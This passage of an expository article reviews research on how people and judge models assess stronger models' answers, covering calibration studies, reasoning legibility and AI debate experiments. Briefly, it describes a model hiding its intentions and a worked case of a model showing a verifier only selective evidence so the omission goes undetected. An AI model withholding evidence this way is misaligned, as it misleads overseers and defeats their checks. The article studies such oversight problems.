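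Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a small demonstration, and all the models in it date from 2024. The judge's squared errors depend on both its calibration and its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so they do not show how well calibrated it was. They also compare the judge with the truth rather than with the stronger model's probabilities, since the researchers did not ask the stronger model for any.

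More generally, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a judge's approval of a model's answers can rise without the answers becoming more correct.

### Whether the displayed reasoning is the reasoning used

None of these methods requires a model's explanation to describe how the model reached its answer, though a verifier reading the explanation may assume that it does. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, from explainability, which concerns how the model actually reasoned. A solution can be legible even if the model reached the answer in a different way.

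In Kim and Lee's method, the solver finds the answer and the translator rewrites the solver's reasoning for the verifier to read. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so a faithful translation could give reasons entirely different from the solver's. In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier reads the prover's answer, subclaims and written argument, but not its internal working.

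Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to look good could make the model less accurate and teach it to hide its intentions. Using a separate translator avoids training the working in this way. But a verifier that reads only the translation can't tell whether the original working contained doubts, failed attempts or evidence for another answer.

This matters little if the displayed reasoning is a complete proof, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it and whatever the model left out. But omitted evidence could change a probability based on partial evidence.

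Suppose a model has reports from two independent witnesses to a fair coin toss, each of whom is right four times in five. One reported heads and the other tails, so the probability of heads is still 0.5. If the model gives a verifier only the heads report and a probability of 0.8, the verifier can confirm that the report is genuine, do the calculation correctly and also arrive at 0.8, with no sign that the other witness existed.

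## People who read a stronger model's answers

Most people who use a language model read its answer and explanation and judge how likely the answer is to be right, without seeing the model's internal probabilities or a proof. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares these judgements with the models' own confidence.

They used multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, and short trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. For multiple choice, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

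Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the model's confidence. Each of them gave a probability that the answer was right, for 40 questions. Steyvers and colleagues scored people and models on two measures:

- Calibration error. They sorted the answers into groups by stated probability and averaged the differences between each group's mean probability and the fraction of its answers that were right.
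- Discrimination. This is the chance that a random right answer received a higher probability than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | The model itself | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, fitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
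| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the first two columns in the upper rows, and the discrimination gap is the same difference in the lower rows. With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. The calibration gap was large for multiple choice but only 0.024 for GPT-4o.

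Some of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the model's confidence evenly, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the selected questions. Someone who had learned to give every answer a probability of 0.85 would be calibrated on the larger sample and 22 points too confident in the experiment. That expectation can't explain the discrimination gap, because it is the same for every answer and so doesn't help anyone rank them.

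Most of these readers had little knowledge to add to the model's. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

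### Longer explanations and fitted wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their real confidence. They also varied the length of the responses. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the degree of confidence, in about nine words.

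Readers gave lower probabilities when the wording was less confident, as they should. They also gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. When told to sound sure, GPT-3.5 explained that the carts would move together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might move in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A reader who checked that reason could have rejected it, but one who noticed only the hesitant tone would have given a correct answer a lower probability.

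Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. They ran no new experiment, but kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 0.65 and "sure" explanations when it was above 0.75. Matching the wording to the confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap (last column of the table).

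The result looks somewhat better than it would in use, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations. The choice of cut-offs may also explain why GPT-4o's readers were better calibrated than GPT-4o itself. The model's internal confidence was somewhat too low on these questions, and cut-offs chosen using the right answers can correct for that.

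People's own multiple-choice answers did not become more accurate. They could tell from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they had no better answer to replace it with. All three models are old by 2026 standards, and the gaps may differ for current ones.

### A text is calibrated if its readers are

A model could also learn to express its confidence without anyone adjusting the prompt. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained one to do this for whole paragraphs. A paragraph contains many claims, so it has no single probability to test. They instead test the forecasts people make after reading it. Someone reads a text z, later meets a related question x, and makes a forecast f(x, z), a probability for each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated for every possible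 answer. The same texts can lead to calibrated forecasts from one reader but not from another who interprets "fairly sure" differently.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in three steps:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same trivia topic. A larger model merges them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph gives roughly those probabilities.
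2. The small model learns to write such merged paragraphs directly.
3. It then writes new paragraphs, and a simulated reader uses each one to forecast the answer to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

Like Arthur's payment to Merlin, this reward is highest on average when the probability is accurate, so exaggeration lowers the average reward. The simulated reader is a pair of small networks. One lists the answers that the paragraph mentions, and the other gives each a probability. Both learn by imitating a larger language model that is given the same paragraphs, so training didn't require thousands of forecasts from people.

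In the final tests, Band and colleagues told both human readers and a large language model reader to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. On new trivia questions, both kinds of reader made much better calibrated forecasts from the calibration-trained model's answers than from those of a model trained only to be correct, and the answers were at least as accurate. The calibration-trained model's stated confidences also varied widely, so it had not learned to give its average accuracy every time. Its calibration error was similar to that of GPT-4, a model with far more factual knowledge.

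These results show that a text can pass a probability on to a reader. Because readers had to set aside their own knowledge, the tests don't show whether they could have noticed a mistake. Band and colleagues say that this kind of reading isn't hard. If a paragraph lists the possible answers with percentages, the reader only has to find them.

### When the questions changed

Band and colleagues trained the model only on trivia questions, then tested it on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, science exam questions and biomedical questions written by experts. They also asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. In every case the trained model was better calibrated than the versions that gave no confidences.

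This is encouraging, since no theorem about changes of distribution guarantees anything for kinds of question absent from training. But the readers in all of these tests were simulated, so it is unclear how well people would do. Beating a model that states everything as fact is also a low standard on questions where both often make mistakes.

In the biographies, accuracy rose along with calibration, and Band and colleagues attribute part of this to vaguer claims, such as that an engineer had "a profound impact" on racing cars. A reader can make calibrated forecasts from vague sentences and still learn nothing about a question that needs a date or a name.

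### Beliefs before and after a debate

The readers in these experiments had few opinions about the answers, but people often do have opinions, which may affect how they respond to a model. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease. Each person marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. They then either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or talked to a single copy arguing for a randomly assigned side. In both cases they could ask questions, and afterwards they judged the claim again.

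| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the study's summary, debate improved results by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures compare final results under debate with final results under a single adviser. Both groups gained about 7 points between the start and end of debate, so the sceptics' prior views did not stop them from learning as much as the others. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a single adviser.

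A single adviser could move people toward the truth or away from it. When it argued for the truth, 75% of the judges who had been wrong ended up right. When it argued for a falsehood, 51% of the judges who had been right ended up wrong. Mainstream judges were more likely than sceptics to give up a correct answer (61% against 39%).

Judges who were wrong before the debate were also more likely to change to the right answer if they were less confident. Of those with a confidence of 40 or less, 62% changed to the right answer, compared with 33% of those above 70.

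Rahman and colleagues report that people were better calibrated after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, with squared errors of 0.231 and 0.335. Both figures are poor, since giving 0.5 to every answer would score 0.25. After the debates, 70.1% of answers were right, so giving 0.7 to every answer would have scored 0.21, better than the judges' own confidences. Debate improved the judges' answers, but their confidence still carried little useful information.

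### A follow-up with a newer model

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and topics on which people had weaker opinions, such as nuclear fusion and black holes. This test is more recent, though stronger models have appeared since.

Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research into them. After reading one debate or questioning one adviser, they chose again.

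| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Adviser, correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 | 73 |
| Adviser, mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 | 74 |

After debate, about a third of the people who were initially wrong about the specific statement changed to the right answer, whether their general belief was mistaken (13 of 36) or correct (6 of 18). I inferred these counts from the percentages. Debate seems to have helped the group with a mistaken general belief far more because more of them started out wrong and so could improve. On these small numbers, a mistaken general belief did not make people harder to correct.

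The overall gain from debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically significant, but neither group's gain was significant alone. The single adviser made people much more confident but no more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helps people judge questions it did not cover. Other participants read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the debated statement. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because the participants' accuracy was not significantly better than guessing and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

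People's confidence was somewhat informative after a debate. In a larger pool of participants, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85. If we read the scale as a probability, these more confident people were still overconfident. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their answers.

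Language models gained less consistently as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Neither study recorded the debating model's own probability, and each debater argued for the side it was given. If a judge moves from 0.5 to 0.7 in response to the arguments, we therefore can't tell whether the judge has moved closer to the model's probability.

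### Trusting a number and checking a reason

A person can do well with a model's help without checking its answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked again at a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people were right more often after shorter conversations, and most often when they didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

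Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of yes/no questions, and the model is right 75% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. If the person guesses on the rest, they get 65% right overall. If they accept the model's answers on the rest, they get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5%. That is more than the person or the model gets alone, and the person hasn't checked any of the answers they accepted. As the model improves, the person knows better on fewer questions, so this strategy corrects fewer of its mistakes.

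People don't always judge a model's answers better when they put in more effort. In a first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time on difficult two-choice questions, and people who discussed the questions with it were right 69% of the time. In their main experiment, 106 people read long answers from GPT-4 on law, surgery and translation, and then researched the claims online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up gave no overall advantage.

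If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, a reader can adopt that number on trust. This is reasonable if the model is calibrated on that kind of question and the reader knows nothing more about the answer. A model that is calibrated over all questions can still be miscalibrated on one kind, like the disease predictor that failed for patients with a rare medical history, so the reader needs the model's record on the kind of question at hand. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to 100 answers about contract law and only 50 are right. A lawyer who adopts 0.8 for all of them has an average squared error of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from always using 0.5.

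Checking a reason gives the reader evidence about the answer that the number alone does not. Suppose the lawyer can tell when the model has cited a case that doesn't exist. Of 100 contract answers, the lawyer finds that 40 contain such a citation and 10 of those are right, while 40 of the other 60 are right. The lawyer can then assign a probability of 0.25 to contract answers with a nonexistent case and 0.67 to those without one.
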